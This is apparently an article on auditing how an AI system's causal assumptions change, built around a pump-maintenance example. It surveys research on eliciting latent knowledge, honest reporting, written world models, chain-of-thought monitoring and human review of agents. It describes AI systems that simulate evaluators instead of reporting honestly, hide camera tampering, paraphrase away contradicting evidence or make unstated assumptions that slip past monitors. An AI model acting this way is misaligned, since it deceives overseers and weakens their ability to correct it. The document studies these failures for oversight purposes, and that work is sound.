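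The pump system's old variable has the same defect. Suppose a pump has 8 units of vibration, 4 from shaking and 4 from humming, and the new version forecasts a 40% risk of failure. A heavier mounting would stop the shaking and a rubber sleeve would stop the humming, so either would halve the vibration. The new version forecasts a 15% risk with the mounting and 40% with the sleeve. If the auditor asks only what would happen if vibration fell by half, the answer depends on which method the system assumes. The auditor might then report that the effect of vibration has become weaker or stronger, when the system has stopped treating vibration as a single variable.

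To address this, the auditor can name several concrete ways of making the change and compare the system's forecasts for each. If the forecasts agree, the auditor can keep using the old variable. The comparison also helps detect when the system has merged two variables. A system that used to distinguish shaking from humming, but now tracks only their total, will give the same forecast for the mounting and the sleeve. Its answer will look more definite than before, even though at least one of the two forecasts must be wrong.

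### When a coarser model still supports causal claims

Rubenstein, Weichwald and colleagues (2017), in *Causal Consistency of Structural Equation Models*, state the general condition that a coarser causal model has to meet. They take a detailed model with variables X, a coarser one with variables Y, and a function τ that computes coarse values from detailed ones, as an alignment map does for activations. A second function, ω, matches each intervention on the detailed model with one on the coarser model. The coarser model is an exact transformation of the detailed one if

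P_i(τ(X)) = P(Y | do(ω(i))) for every allowed intervention i

As in causal abstraction, intervening on the finer model and then translating the result must agree with intervening on the coarser model directly, but here the results being compared are probabilities. Total cholesterol doesn't meet this requirement because two interventions with different results both correspond to do(total = medium).

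Rubenstein and colleagues add two requirements for ω. Every intervention on the coarser model must correspond to at least one on the detailed model, since otherwise the coarser model would include actions that nobody could carry out. The matching must also preserve the order in which interventions build on each other. Suppose a pump always has one unit of shaking, while its humming varies. Stopping the humming fixes the total at 1, and stopping the shaking as well fixes it at 0. An engineer can stop the shaking while keeping the humming off. But in a model that contains only the total, setting it to 0 contradicts setting it to 1, so the engineer would seem to have to undo the first step.

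They also prove that some simplifications are safe. In a model without feedback loops, an analyst can drop any variable that no allowed intervention sets. A system that inserts metal fatigue between vibration and failure is therefore consistent with a model that omits fatigue, as long as nobody can treat the metal directly. An analyst can sometimes also replace several variables with their average. Suppose one unit of vibration at a pump's front bearing adds 0.3 to the damage at one seal and 0.2 at another, while a unit at the rear bearing adds 0.1 and 0.4. Each unit adds 0.5 in total, so the average damage depends only on the average vibration. If the two totals differed, the average damage would also depend on which bearing vibrated.

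These results depend on which interventions are allowed. If the heavier mounting is the only remedy available, vibration has a single effect for the factory's purposes, because the total falls only when the shaking falls. Once a supplier sells rubber sleeves, the same variable becomes ambiguous, even though neither the pumps nor the system has changed. The auditor should therefore list the interventions available to the operator, check the condition for each, and repeat the check when the list grows. No real system will satisfy the condition exactly, so the auditor also has to decide how large a difference in forecasts to tolerate. Rubenstein and colleagues left an approximate version of their condition to later work.

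### Recovering variables from raw data

The check is straightforward once the auditor knows that the new variables are shaking and humming, but finding that out is harder. *Causality in cognitive neuroscience* (2020) reports no known, generally applicable method for learning causal variables from complex data. The field of causal representation learning studies when this is possible. It assumes that hidden variables Z* produce the raw data, such as sensor recordings, through an unknown function, and tries to recover the variables and the arrows between them.

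Exact recovery is generally impossible without assumptions, according to *A Dialogue between Causal and Traditional Representation Learning* (2026). In the simplest case, the best result has the form

Z_j = ψ_j(Z*_π(j))

where π reorders the variables and each ψ_j is a reversible function. Every recovered variable then corresponds to one true variable, but with no label and on an unknown scale. A weaker result recovers only blocks. For example, the learner might know that two recovered variables jointly represent wear and vibration without being able to separate them.

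Most of the theorems require data from interventions, and hard interventions, which override a variable's causes, allow more precise recovery than soft ones. For hidden variables that combine linearly to produce the data, *Score-based Causal Representation Learning with Interventions* (2023) proves that a hard intervention on each variable is enough to recover the variables up to order and scale. Soft interventions still recover the causal graph if the relations between the variables are suitably non-linear, but they don't fully separate the variables. *Multi-Domain Empirical Bayes for Linearly-Mixed Causal Representations* (2026) reviews results in which each variable remains mixed with its parents. *Linear Causal Representation Learning from Unknown Multi-node Interventions* (2024) includes a theorem in which each intervention affects several unknown variables at once, and the mixing can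 extend to all of a variable's ancestors. The graph then shows which variables affect which others, but not whether they do so directly.

*Interventional Causal Representation Learning* (2022) proves that passive observation can be enough without interventions under certain conditions, one of which is that the range of values each variable can take doesn't depend on the others. But even with interventional data, *Nonparametric Identifiability of Causal Representations from Unknown Interventions* (2023) shows that the uncertainty about order and scale can't be removed without more direct supervision.

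Someone has to name the recovered variables, for instance by comparing them with pumps that engineers have inspected. The strengths of arrows have no fixed unit, so a coefficient can change between versions while the causal assumption stays the same, as happens when a probe drifts. The auditor can avoid this problem by comparing the versions' forecasts for the same physical intervention, such as fitting a particular damper.

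Mixing with parents is more serious because it brings back the cholesterol problem. Suppose the recovered variable is vibration plus half of wear. Under Model A, raising this variable through wear increases failures, while raising it through vibration doesn't. The auditor's variable predicts failure well but has no definite effect on it.

The theorems also limit what an auditor can infer from a change of variables. If ordinary logs are compatible with several sets of variables, two versions trained on them could use different sets and both predict accurately, so the difference would not show that either version was wrong. The theorems also do not guarantee that a network uses the variables that produced its training data, so an auditor still needs to use interventions to test anything recovered from activations.

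### Goals that refer to a discarded model

A change of variables can also alter what a system pursues. de Blanc (2011), in *Ontological Crises in Artificial Agents' Value Systems*, considers an agent whose programmers wrote its goal in terms of its original model. For example, the goal might be to keep a room at a certain temperature, defined by the movement of atoms. If the agent adopts a quantum model in which atoms are not basic objects, it may no longer be clear which states satisfy the goal.

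He proposes translating the new model's states into the old model's. A function φ gives, for each new state, the probability that it corresponds to each old state. The value of a new state is then the average value of the old states, weighted by those probabilities. To choose φ, the agent also needs a function that translates in the other direction. It looks for the pair of functions that best lets each model simulate the other. To test a pair, the agent translates a state, predicts the result of an action in the other model, translates the result back, and compares it with the direct prediction. The two models' predictions of what the agent's sensors will show should also match.

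In the test case, an agent believes it is in a corridor with four positions and wants to stand at the right end. It then discovers there are five positions. The best translation from ten runs matched each end of the new corridor to the same end of the old one, and split the new middle position about evenly between the old model's two inner positions. The agent would still go to the right end, as most people would expect.

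The right end is an easy target because the agent can see when it is there. If its goal had been to stand one step from the right end, the same translation would have given full value to the fourth position and about half to the middle one. The translation also loses information. When the middle position is translated into the old model and back, it comes out as the middle position only 28% of the time. De Blanc says the method is ad hoc and takes too much computation for large models.

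Suppose the factory has told its system to keep vibration below 5 units. After the split, the system might apply the limit to shaking alone and leave loudly humming pumps running. Its decisions would change even though nobody edited the goal and its assumptions about what breaks pumps may be correct. An auditor who finds a new set of variables should therefore check how the system now interprets every instruction that uses the old ones.

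### Asking the system

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) examines whether developers can train a system to explain itself in the auditor's terms. Its example is an AI that guards a diamond. The AI predicts what a camera will show after each possible sequence of actions and carries out a sequence whose predicted footage looks good to people. Some sequences would let a thief take the diamond and leave a convincing picture in front of the camera. To predict the footage correctly, the AI must in some sense represent the tampering, but people watching the footage would not see it.

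Suppose the developers add a reporter, a component that reads the system's internal state and answers questions such as "Is the diamond in the room?" They train it on cases simple enough for people to be sure of the answer. Christiano and colleagues describe two reporters that this training could produce:

- The direct translator works out the answer from the system's own variables. If the system represents what is at each point in space, the translator finds the diamond's coordinates and checks whether they are inside the room.
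- The human simulator predicts what a person would conclude from the footage and gives that as the answer.

The translator and the simulator give the same answers on every training case where people are right, so the training score can't separate them. If people sometimes make mistakes, training favours the simulator because it reproduces those mistakes. Their answers differ only when the evidence would fool a person. In the factory, a loose sensor might make a worn pump look quiet in the log, while the system infers from the pump's power use that the bearing is grinding. The translator would then report wear, while the simulator would report a healthy pump.

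Better training data helps up to a point. One person could secretly tamper with the camera and then supply the correct labels, so that a reporter imitating an ordinary observer would give wrong answers. An auditor can similarly loosen the sensors on pumps known to be worn. This catches the simplest kind of simulator, but not one that reasons from the evidence as well as anyone could using human concepts. Such a reporter would fail only when the explanation involved something people have no concept of, which is where the auditor most needs help.

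The developers could also penalise complex reporters. This might favour the translator, which needs only a kind of dictionary, over the simulator, which needs a whole model of human reasoning. But if the system's own model is large enough, the dictionary becomes longer than the model of a person. A penalty on computing time can fail in a similar way, though Christiano and colleagues consider it more promising. In a later contest for solutions, some entrants suggested rewarding reporters whose answers vary with the system's internal state. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a counterexample in which a simulator uses that state as a source of random numbers to choose among the stories a person would find plausible.

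These arguments don't show how often training produces a simulator. Their purpose is to help find methods that work in the worst case, so describing one plausible situation in which a method fails is enough to reject it.

### What the impossibility theorem proves

Friedl, Ward and colleagues (2026), in *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge*, formalize the problem using causal influence diagrams, which are causal models with added nodes for an agent's decisions and the utility it receives. One model describes the real environment and another describes what the agent believes about it. An answer is truthful if it is correct in the real environment, and honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable, given what it observes. A football referee who wrongly believes his linesmen have taken bribes may ignore their accurate reports and make a wrong but honest call.

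An evaluator rewards the agent's answers according to the evaluator's own best guess. The agent is robustly capable, meaning that it behaves optimally under every shift in its environment. The main theorem has three conditions:

- The evaluator makes no mistakes during training.
- There is at least one situation outside training in which the evaluator would make a mistake.
- The training method is indifferent between all agents that are robustly capable in the training situations.

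Under these conditions, the method may produce an agent that reports what the evaluator would believe instead of an honest one. The proof relies on both agents earning the same reward throughout training, so the method doesn't exclude either.

The theorem rules out certainty that the agent will be honest, but not a high probability of it. It also does not apply to methods that are not indifferent, such as those that use the agent's activations as well as its answers. Friedl and colleagues suggest using interpretability methods in this way, though they offer no solution.

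A stronger companion theorem shows that if during training the evaluator makes mistakes that the agent can learn to predict, every robustly capable agent will be dishonest and simulate the evaluator. This result relies on Richens and Everitt's theorem, so that theorem's restrictions also apply.

Two further restrictions on the theorems matter for an audit of causal assumptions. The theorems cover questions about the values of variables, such as whether a bearing is worn, but not questions about causal structure, such as whether vibration causes failure. They also assume that the agent and its developers share the same variables and that every question refers clearly to one of them, so ontology mismatch is an additional problem. Even a perfectly honest system can't give one figure for the effect of halving vibration if its forecast depends on whether the shaking or the humming stops. Someone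 first has to decide what "vibration" means in the system's terms.

A small experiment shows what a method that falls short of certainty might achieve. In *Evaluation-Conditioned Training*, Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) trained a language model to judge answers to one-digit additions, using a reward that often favoured agreeing with the user. They told the model in each prompt how easily the evaluator could be swayed, then tested it with a stricter evaluator than any in training. It accepted 21.6% of wrong answers, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without such labels. In effect, the model still simulates an evaluator, but it is prompted to simulate a better one. Three of the nine training runs failed to overcome the model's tendency to agree. The experiment also involved only familiar concepts.

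### Translating the system's variables

A linear translation, which computes each human concept as a weighted sum of the system's features, might bridge a mismatch between the system's variables and the auditor's. Lang and Forré (2025), in *Modeling Human Beliefs about AI Behavior for Scalable Oversight*, develop the idea for the related problem of learning what people value when they misjudge what an AI has done. In one case they cite, people watching a video approved of a simulated robot hand because it seemed to be holding a ball, when the hand was only in front of the ball. Developers who knew about this mistaken belief could have inferred that the viewers valued grasping the ball.

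Lang and Forré represent a person's ontology as a set of features. To value a course of action, they multiply how strongly each feature is present by how much the person likes it, then add up the results. Developers won't know the person's exact features, but they can use a substitute model with different ones. The substitute can represent the person's values and feedback if a linear map converts its features into the person's and fits what the person believes about each observation. Lang and Forré compare this to sparse autoencoders, whose features also come from a linear map, and suggest adapting large AI models to provide the substitute. Their result is theoretical and their proposal is preliminary, and they didn't test either on a system's causal assumptions.

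A linear translation can be accurate and still useless for causal questions. Total cholesterol is exactly LDL plus HDL, and total vibration is exactly shaking plus humming, but the effect of changing either total depends on which component changes. An auditor should therefore check that a translation gives the right values on new records, then apply Rubenstein and colleagues' condition to the interventions that the operator can carry out. Some concepts have no linear translation. Christiano and colleagues imagine a translator that detects the diamond by checking whether two of the system's variables are equal, which a weighted sum can't do.

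### Learning the system's variables

Auditors could learn the system's variables instead of translating them into familiar ones. For the pump, this may take an afternoon with two sensors and some recordings. The auditor can then ask about shaking and humming directly. Christiano and colleagues consider how far this could go if AI assistants helped people develop new concepts through experiments and explanations. They object that teaching people everything a system has learned might take far more computation than training the system did, because training can find a pattern that predicts well without finding an explanation of it.

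"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" also discusses imitative generalisation, which searches for the change to people's model of the world that would most improve their predictions. People would then use the improved model to label difficult cases. They could find concepts faster this way than through ordinary science, but the best model for prediction might not include the concepts of a diamond or a robber. People who adopted it could predict the camera footage without being able to say whether the diamond was safe.

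The authors worry most about messy mismatches, in which the system's variables are neither finer nor coarser versions of human concepts and may not look like concepts at all. They hope that people who could study such a model directly would recognise the right correspondence with everyday things when they saw it, perhaps much sooner than they could have discovered the model themselves. However, the authors had no procedure for confirming that a correspondence is correct, and a human simulator would also offer one that looked right to the people checking it.

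## Systems that write their causal model down

If a pump-maintenance system kept its causal model in a file, an auditor could read the arrows instead of decoding them from activations. A text comparison of two versions would show what changed, and an edit history would show when. Researchers have built several agents that work roughly like this. The agents differ in how much of the model a person can read and in how much their actions depend on it.

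### Arrows that switch with a hidden state

Pushing a door opens it only if it is unlocked. To handle such cases, *Curious Causality-Seeking Agents Learn Meta Causal World* (Zhao, Li and colleagues, 2025) describes an agent that switches between several causal graphs, collectively called a meta-causal graph. One network assigns each situation to one of a fixed number of hidden states. Another turns that state into a table with a probability for every possible arrow. When the door is locked, the probability of the arrow from pushing to opening should be close to zero.

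The agent earns a reward for intervening in situations where the arrows are most uncertain. After setting a variable X_i, it measures the effect on X_j as

Δ_ij = log P(X_j | X, do(X_i = x)) − log P(X_j | X)

where X is the situation before the intervention and X_j is the value one step later. Training raises the probability of the arrow from X_i to X_j if Δ_ij is positive and lowers it if Δ_ij is negative. Every training step is therefore a small edit, and no single event marks the moment an arrow appears.

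Zhao, Li and colleagues tested the agent in a simulated environment called Chemical, whose causal graph depends on the state of its objects. In unfamiliar states with two corrupted variables, the agent predicted the outcome correctly 63% of the time in one version of the task, compared with 58% for the best earlier method. Results varied between runs by more than this five-point gap. The researchers also compared a learned graph with the true one, but report no human review of the edits.

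A person can read the table of arrows but not the rule for switching between tables, because that rule is in a network's weights. The paper's theorem guarantees recovery of the hidden states only up to relabelling, so "state 1" in one version may be "state 2" in the next, and a line-by-line comparison would show changes that didn't happen. When the researchers allowed four states in a task that needed two, the agent learned near-duplicates, which an auditor could mistake for a newly discovered context. The auditor should match states by the situations that trigger them.

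### Graphs drafted by a language model

In *Causal-aware Large Language Models*, Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) store a simpler causal model, a matrix with 1 where one thing causes another and 0 where it doesn't. Their agent plays Crafter, a two-dimensional game similar to Minecraft. A language model reads a description of the agent's surroundings and proposes causal links, such as one from trees to wood.

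The system then tests the proposed arrows in a separate copy of the game. To test the arrow from trees to wood, it places trees around the agent and has the agent chop one. If the amount of wood changes, the system keeps the arrow. The language model uses the corrected graph to choose goals, and a second network, trained by trial and error, pursues them.

After a million steps, the agent scored 18.9% on a measure that combines its success rates on 22 achievements. It scored 14.7% without the tests and 14.9% without the initial graph. An agent with neither a language model nor a graph scored 15.6%. An untested graph therefore didn't help, which suggests that the graph's content affects how the agent plays. Chen and colleagues don't report any review of individual edits to the graph.

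The test can't distinguish direct causes from indirect ones. Chopping a tree eventually makes a pickaxe possible, so the matrix could gain an entry linking trees directly to pickaxes, even though wood comes in between. The test also depends on the agent's skill. An agent that can't yet chop would wrongly conclude that trees have no effect on wood. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that limited skill early in training hinders the updates.

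### A rulebook and a program

*Memento 3* (Zhao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) describes the most readable of these systems, an agent built for ARC-AGI-3, a set of video games whose rules the player has to work out. The agent keeps a rulebook in ordinary English and a Python program that implements the rules. Git, a version-control system, saves every version of both. The agent's language model, Claude Opus 5, never changes, so everything the agent learns about a game is in these files and its record of past moves.

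The agent revises its model in five steps:

1. It makes a move and records the resulting screen.
2. If the program predicted a different screen, the agent stops and the language model decides whether a rule is wrong or the program implements a correct rule badly.
3. If a rule is wrong, the language model rewrites the rulebook.
4. It then rewrites the program to match.
5. The new program replays every recorded move and must predict all 4,096 cells of every screen. The language model also judges whether the program is faithful to the rulebook.

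Only a program that passes both checks goes to the planner, which uses it to search for a winning sequence of moves. In one game, the agent went through eleven versions of the rulebook and at one point reversed its rule for how the cursor moves.

The agent cleared all 25 public games using 44% as many actions as people needed. When the researchers removed the rulebook in three games and kept the program, the agent still cleared every level but used 677 actions instead of 617. No person approves the edits, and the planner runs the program rather than the English rules, so an auditor who reads only the rules is relying on the language model's assessment that the two match.

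Exact replay suits games in which the same move always has the same result. It would fail in a factory, where one pump can break while an identical one keeps running. Even in the Atari game Pong, which the researchers also tested, the program's replays still had some errors in the picture and the paddles' movement. An auditor of a pump system would have to decide how large a mismatch should trigger an edit. The system will rewrite its rules after chance breakdowns if the threshold is too low, and will miss real changes if it is too high.

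Some proposals for self-revising causal models are harder to inspect. *Self-Evolving Cognitive Framework via Causal World Modeling for Embodied Scientific Intelligence* (Yu and Inamura, 2026) describes a conceptual framework for robots in which one operator uses a robot's experience to update the causal mechanisms, the noise and the robot's policy. The mechanisms are learned parameters, not text. If a robot's behaviour changed after such an update, the cause could be a revised causal assumption or just a revised policy.

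### Recording the evidence for each arrow

Git shows what changed, but an auditor also needs to know why. *CauProphet* (Wu and Lu, 2026) describes an agent that stores the evidence for and against each causal relationship and the conditions under which it applies. The store contains a graph and written explanations, and the agent keeps old versions of the explanations with the reason for each change.

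For every relationship in the graph, the agent calculates

L = h + (weights of supporting claims) − (weights of contradicting claims)

where h reflects the agent's initial confidence. The probability that the relationship holds is 1/(1 + e^(−L)). A claim has a weight of 0.5, 1 or 2, depending on whether the language model's confidence in it is low, medium or high. Suppose h is 0.75, one high-confidence claim supports the relationship and one medium-confidence claim contradicts it. Then L is 1.75 and the probability is 85%. An auditor can trace this figure back to the individual claims.

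The fixed weights make the record easy to check but can misstate the strength of the evidence. The damper trial with 6 failures among 40 pumps should add 1.94 to the log odds of Model A, close to the maximum weight of 2. A trial ten times as large with the same failure rate should add 19.4, but it would still add at most 2 because CauProphet allows each source only one claim per relationship.

In tests on financial data, the agent's formulas for ranking stocks had an average correlation of 0.051 with the next day's returns, compared with 0.041 for an agent with ordinary text notes, though the agent with text notes did slightly better in one of the two studies. On 24 forecasting questions, CauProphet's top answer before the outcome was known was right 28.6% of the time, compared with 21.3% for a basic agent. These tests measure performance, and the agent itself decides when to revise its knowledge.

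The case studies show why an auditor should compare the whole store. After advising on a purchase and after analysing a classroom experiment, the agent saved a new written lesson but left its lasting graph unchanged, so an auditor who compared only the graphs would have missed both lessons.

### Wrong assumptions that never trigger an edit

An edit history records how the system responded to contradictions, so it shows little about a wrong assumption that was never contradicted. Suppose Model B is true but the system's file contains Model A. The system never recommends a damper, and the logs fit both models equally well, so after ten years the wrong assumption still has no failed predictions against it.

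*Memento 3* states this condition formally. A model can survive indefinitely if the agent, while following it, never meets a situation where the model mispredicts the result of the action it chooses. The paper also shows that exact replay leaves the relative probabilities of all surviving models unchanged. In the single-model version, the language model then chooses among the survivors, preferring simpler rules and code. The absence of recorded mispredictions therefore shows only that the model fits what the agent has seen.

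Keeping several models can expose such errors. When the researchers had the agent maintain two models in one game and choose at random between their plans, it needed 597 actions instead of 899. The factory could similarly keep both Model A and Model B and occasionally fit a damper based on Model B. An auditor should ask which rival models the system considered and whether it ever took an action that could distinguish between them.

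*EvoBelief* (2026) goes further in testing revisions, since its agent runs controlled experiments on a new hypothesis before adopting it. But a mismatch prompts the hypothesis, so an assumption that never causes a mismatch could still go untested. *Learning Explicit Behavioral Models with Adaptive Questions and World-Model Probes* (2026) selects edits by whether the stored mechanisms predict the effects of interventions, as well as by task score. The prediction check matters because a system can act correctly for the wrong reason.

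The system may also miss a contradiction. According to *Agentic Cognitive Depth* (2026), current language-model agents can paraphrase a result that contradicts earlier information so that it seems to agree. If a pump system summarises a failed damper trial as "results broadly in line with expectations", the file stays the same and the history shows no sign of a problem. The auditor therefore needs the raw evidence as well as the system's notes on it.

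### Safety proposals that need a readable model

*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes basing safety guarantees on an inspectable world model, which describes mathematically how an AI system affects its surroundings. The framework also includes a specification of which effects are acceptable and a verifier, which checks that the system meets the specification in the world model, ideally by producing a proof that others can check.

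They grade world models by how much assurance they provide:

- Level 0 has no explicit model, only the assumptions implicit in the training data and tests.
- Level 1 is a trained simulator that people can't read.
- Level 2 is a learned generator of causal models. People can test whether it gives enough weight to models that scientists have written.
- Level 3 consists of probabilistic causal models that human experts have fully audited, though machine learning may have helped to write them.
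- Level 4 requires a formal proof that the model is a sound simplification of the laws of physics.
- Level 5 does without a world model, because the specification must hold in every possible world.

The program in *Memento 3* is readable enough for a level 3 audit, but no expert audits it. In the meta-causal graph, people can inspect the arrows but not the network that switches them.

In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025), Bengio, Cohen and colleagues propose Scientist AI, a system that explains the world without pursuing goals in it. One component generates theories that explain the data, and another answers questions by weighing the theories' predictions. If the system considered Models A and B equally likely, it would forecast a failure rate of 10.1% with dampers and could report how far the two models disagree. Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system as a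 guardrail that blocks another AI's action if the risk of harm is too high.

Both are research programmes rather than finished systems. The British research agency ARIA funded the guaranteed-safety approach with £59 million through a programme called Safeguarded AI, and Bengio founded a non-profit, LawZero, in 2025 to develop Scientist AI.

The hardest problem for both is describing the real world correctly. A proof holds only for the model in the file. If the file contains Model B, a verifier can correctly prove that dampers bring the failure rate below 7%, but the factory's actual rate may still be 14% if Model A is true. Writing the model in English doesn't remove ontology mismatch. The word "vibration" in the file might refer only to shaking, while the engineers who approve the file take it to include humming.

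Size is another obstacle. Even if experts know the causal order of 1,000 variables, they have 499,500 possible arrows to consider before they check the strength of each effect and the conditions under which it applies. Limiting the model to one factory or one power grid makes an audit more feasible, but the guarantee then doesn't cover anything that happens outside that factory or grid.

Critics also worry that safe systems of this kind would be less capable. A verifier has to reject a good plan if it can't prove the plan safe, and a network may have learned patterns that nobody can write down as rules. *Memento 3* is some evidence against this worry. It scored 59 points higher, on a 100-point scale, than the same language model in ARC Prize's standard setup. The two setups differ in other ways too, and the games are small worlds with fixed rules, so the result is weak evidence of how such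 systems would perform in hospitals or factories.

Scientist AI also depends on its components being consistent with each other. It answers questions with a neural network trained to approximate what its theories imply. If the approximation is poor, people could approve a sound theory and still receive answers that don't follow from it.

### Testing whether the system uses the file

A system with a written causal model may have another one in its weights. The language model in such an agent was trained on a lot of text about machinery, and it could recommend dampers because of that training, regardless of what the file contains. Wu and Lu acknowledge that CauProphet relies more on this prior knowledge when evidence is scarce.

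Most of the experiments on these agents remove the written model and measure how much performance drops. In one scenario of a simulated drone game, CauProphet's survival rate fell from 86% to 79% when the researchers removed its causal memory and related components, though they ran each setup only three times. Such a test shows that the components help, but not that the agent acts on what the file says, because consulting a file might just lead the agent to think for longer. The financial study gives another reason for caution, since CauProphet's written account became more detailed over six periods of price data while its formula stayed exactly the same.

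A better test is to edit the file, predict how the system's actions should change, and measure how often they do. Suppose a damper costs 5% as much as a failure and the file contains Model A. The auditor could proceed as follows:

1. Replace Model A with Model B. The forecast failure rate with a damper should fall from 14% to 6.2%, and the system should start recommending dampers.
2. Weaken the arrow from vibration to failure so that a damper prevents only 3.6 failures per 100 pumps. The system should stop recommending dampers, because they now cost more than they save. This checks that it uses the strength of the arrow and not just its presence.
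3. Reword the file without changing its meaning, or edit an arrow that has nothing to do with dampers. The advice should stay the same.
4. Restore the original file, lock it, and give the system new evidence in conversation. If its advice changes, something other than the file is guiding it.

The auditor should repeat this with many assumptions, writing down the predictions beforehand. If 80 of 100 meaningful edits change the advice as predicted, and 10 of 100 rewordings change it in the same way, the content of the file probably accounts for about 70 of the 80. The auditor should also check whether the 20 edits that had no effect have something in common, such as contradicting common sense, which often overrode the stated evidence in the language models that Ding and Zhang tested.

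The auditor has to choose edits that suit the system's design. In *Memento 3*, changing the rulebook alone would not alter the current plan, because the planner runs the program. An edit to the program would fail the replay check if it contradicted a recorded move, so the auditor has to change a prediction about a situation the agent hasn't met. In CauProphet, the same assumption may appear in both the graph and a written explanation. If the auditor edits only one, the agent might follow the other.

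A high score applies only to the assumptions and situations tested. A system could follow its file when advising on routine maintenance but ignore it in an emergency. The auditor should include the decisions that matter most and repeat the test after retraining, which can make the advice depend less on the file even if the file stays the same.

### Altering the reasoning instead

Many systems don't write down a causal model but do write out their reasoning before they answer. In *Project Ariadne*, Khanzadeh (2026) applied a similar test to this written reasoning. He had an agent based on GPT-4o answer a question step by step, replaced the first step with one that contradicted it, and let the agent continue from there. A second language model compared the new answer with the original, and Khanzadeh counted a violation of faithfulness if the two were nearly the same.

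| Type of question | Average similarity of the two answers | Violations |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 0.94 | 92% |
| Science | 0.97 | 96% |
| Mathematics | 0.67 | 20% |

In one case, the agent had to start from the premise that people are not causing climate change, yet it reached almost the same conclusion as before. Khanzadeh infers that on factual questions the written reasoning has little effect on the answer, which comes from information already stored in the model.

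The experiment doesn't establish this, because the agent wrote new steps after the altered one. Khanzadeh reports that the agent often noticed the contradiction and corrected it. If the planted step is "vibration breaks pumps", a later step adds "but the trial found no benefit from dampers", and the system advises against dampers, its advice follows from the written reasoning. The auditor should count a violation only when the later steps accept the planted claim and the answer ignores it. Repeating the test with the later steps held fixed would help distinguish violations from corrections.

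The numbers are also hard to reconcile. The paper describes 500 questions but reports an overall violation rate of 77% from 30 audited traces. Rates of 92% and 96% would need at least 12 and 23 traces, or 35 in total, so the figures in the table can't all come from those 30. The difference between mathematics and factual questions is plausible, since a model can recall a fact but usually has to work out a sum, but the exact percentages are not a sound basis for judging other systems.

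### Faithful reasoning that a monitor misjudges

Even if the written reasoning drives a system's answers, a monitor may miss mistakes in it. Li, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, argue that evidence of faithfulness doesn't establish monitorability, or vice versa. Reasoning is faithful if it reflects the computation that produces the answer. A behaviour is monitorable if a particular monitor can detect it in new cases more accurately than a simple baseline can.

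Researchers studied a language model that looks for security flaws in computer code. They found a direction in its activations associated with identifying a flaw, and removed the variation along it. This changed the model's verdict in 15 of 59 cases, compared with 5 to 11 for random directions. This is modest evidence that what the model writes about flaws is connected to how it reaches a verdict.

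The researchers then had three other language models grade the analyses as correct, partly correct or incorrect. This jury was given the code, the reasoning, the final answer and a reference answer. Its grades matched the human grades 42% of the time, while always answering "correct" would have matched 53%. Across the analyses of three models, it recognized only 4 of the 34 incorrect ones. In one case, it accepted a claim that certain characters would make a program overrun its memory, although the functions involved all stop at the first such character.

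A second study had the opposite result. The researchers added hints from a supposed authority to factual questions, and a monitor correctly identified when the hint had changed the model's answer. But seven kinds of internal analysis failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change, so the researchers could not verify that the model's written reasoning was faithful. A rule based only on the final answers did as well as the monitor, so the monitor's success didn't show that the written reasoning had helped.

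Li, Ma and colleagues propose that every claim about oversight should include a list of the links it depends on, with each link labeled as supported, unsupported or assumed. Each claim should also include a description of what the monitor saw, because a company's summary of a system's reasoning may leave out doubts and corrections in the original.

An auditor could report on a written causal model in the same way. For the pump system, the auditor might write that editing tests support the link between the file and the system's advice on dampers, that nobody has tested the link for emergencies, and that the audit assumes a reviewer would notice a false arrow. The auditor should also specify whether the reviewer read the file itself or a summary on a dashboard.

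## What human reviewers can check, and when to audit again

An audit that correctly reports a switch from Model B to Model A achieves nothing if the engineer who reads the report approves the new version without noticing what the switch means for dampers. No published study appears to have tested whether people can spot a changed causal assumption in an AI system. The nearest evidence, from people checking the work of AI agents, suggests that clearer reports make reviewers more confident, and perhaps faster, but not much better at finding errors.

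### What people miss when they check an agent's work

*Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 employees of a large technology firm. The participants checked the output of Magentic-UI, an agent that carries out tasks in a web browser and logs its plan, actions and screenshots.

In the first study, participants ran three tasks at once. Among the attempts that finished, 1 of 9 pizza orders went wrong, as did 5 of 10 recipe collections and 10 of 12 calculations of how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. In six of the aquarium attempts, the agent couldn't find the youth price and estimated it. Only three participants noticed, and none of them found the right answer. The agent also assumed that the family lived outside Washington State, which affects the price, and only two participants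 noticed. Another participant saw that the agent wasn't on the official website but decided, "I'm just gonna trust it."

These assumptions were about prices and residence rather than causes, but a causal assumption would be at least as easy to miss, because it also goes unstated and the figure that depends on it looks plausible.

The second study compared three ways of summarising the log. A flowchart showed the agent's steps, a short text linked its claims to screenshots, and a specification listed the task's requirements and the assumptions the agent had made. Participants recognised 39% of wrong answers with the flowchart, 52% with the text and 65% with the specification. Each format came with its own tasks, only two of which had wrong answers, so the tasks may explain part of the difference. Participants took longest with the specification, at about 525 seconds per task compared with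 390 for the others. Those who accepted a wrong answer often said that the agent's process had looked reasonable.

For the third study, Grunde-McLaughlin and colleagues built the specification into the log and linked each requirement and assumption to the evidence for it. Twelve new participants each judged four answers with the original log and four with the new interface. Half of the answers were wrong.

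| | Original log | New interface |
|---|---|---|
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Average time when recognising a wrong answer | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Average confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.6 | 4.8 |

Participants made only two more correct judgements out of 48 with the new interface. The published confidence averages imply that they recognised 13 of the 24 wrong answers with either interface, but rejected two fewer right answers with the new one. These counts can be inferred because confidence ratings are whole numbers, so each average fits only certain numbers of judgements. With so few participants, the time saved could also be due to chance, since its confidence interval includes zero. The interval for the rise in misplaced confidence only just excludes zero.

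The researchers wrote the checklists by hand from the agent's own log. If the log wrongly recorded a requirement as met, the interface showed a green tick. An audit report that relies on a system's account of itself would have the same defect, and a tidy layout would make the error more convincing. The report should begin with each version's measured forecasts and let the reader follow them to the arrows and the evidence.

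### Shortcuts and fatigue

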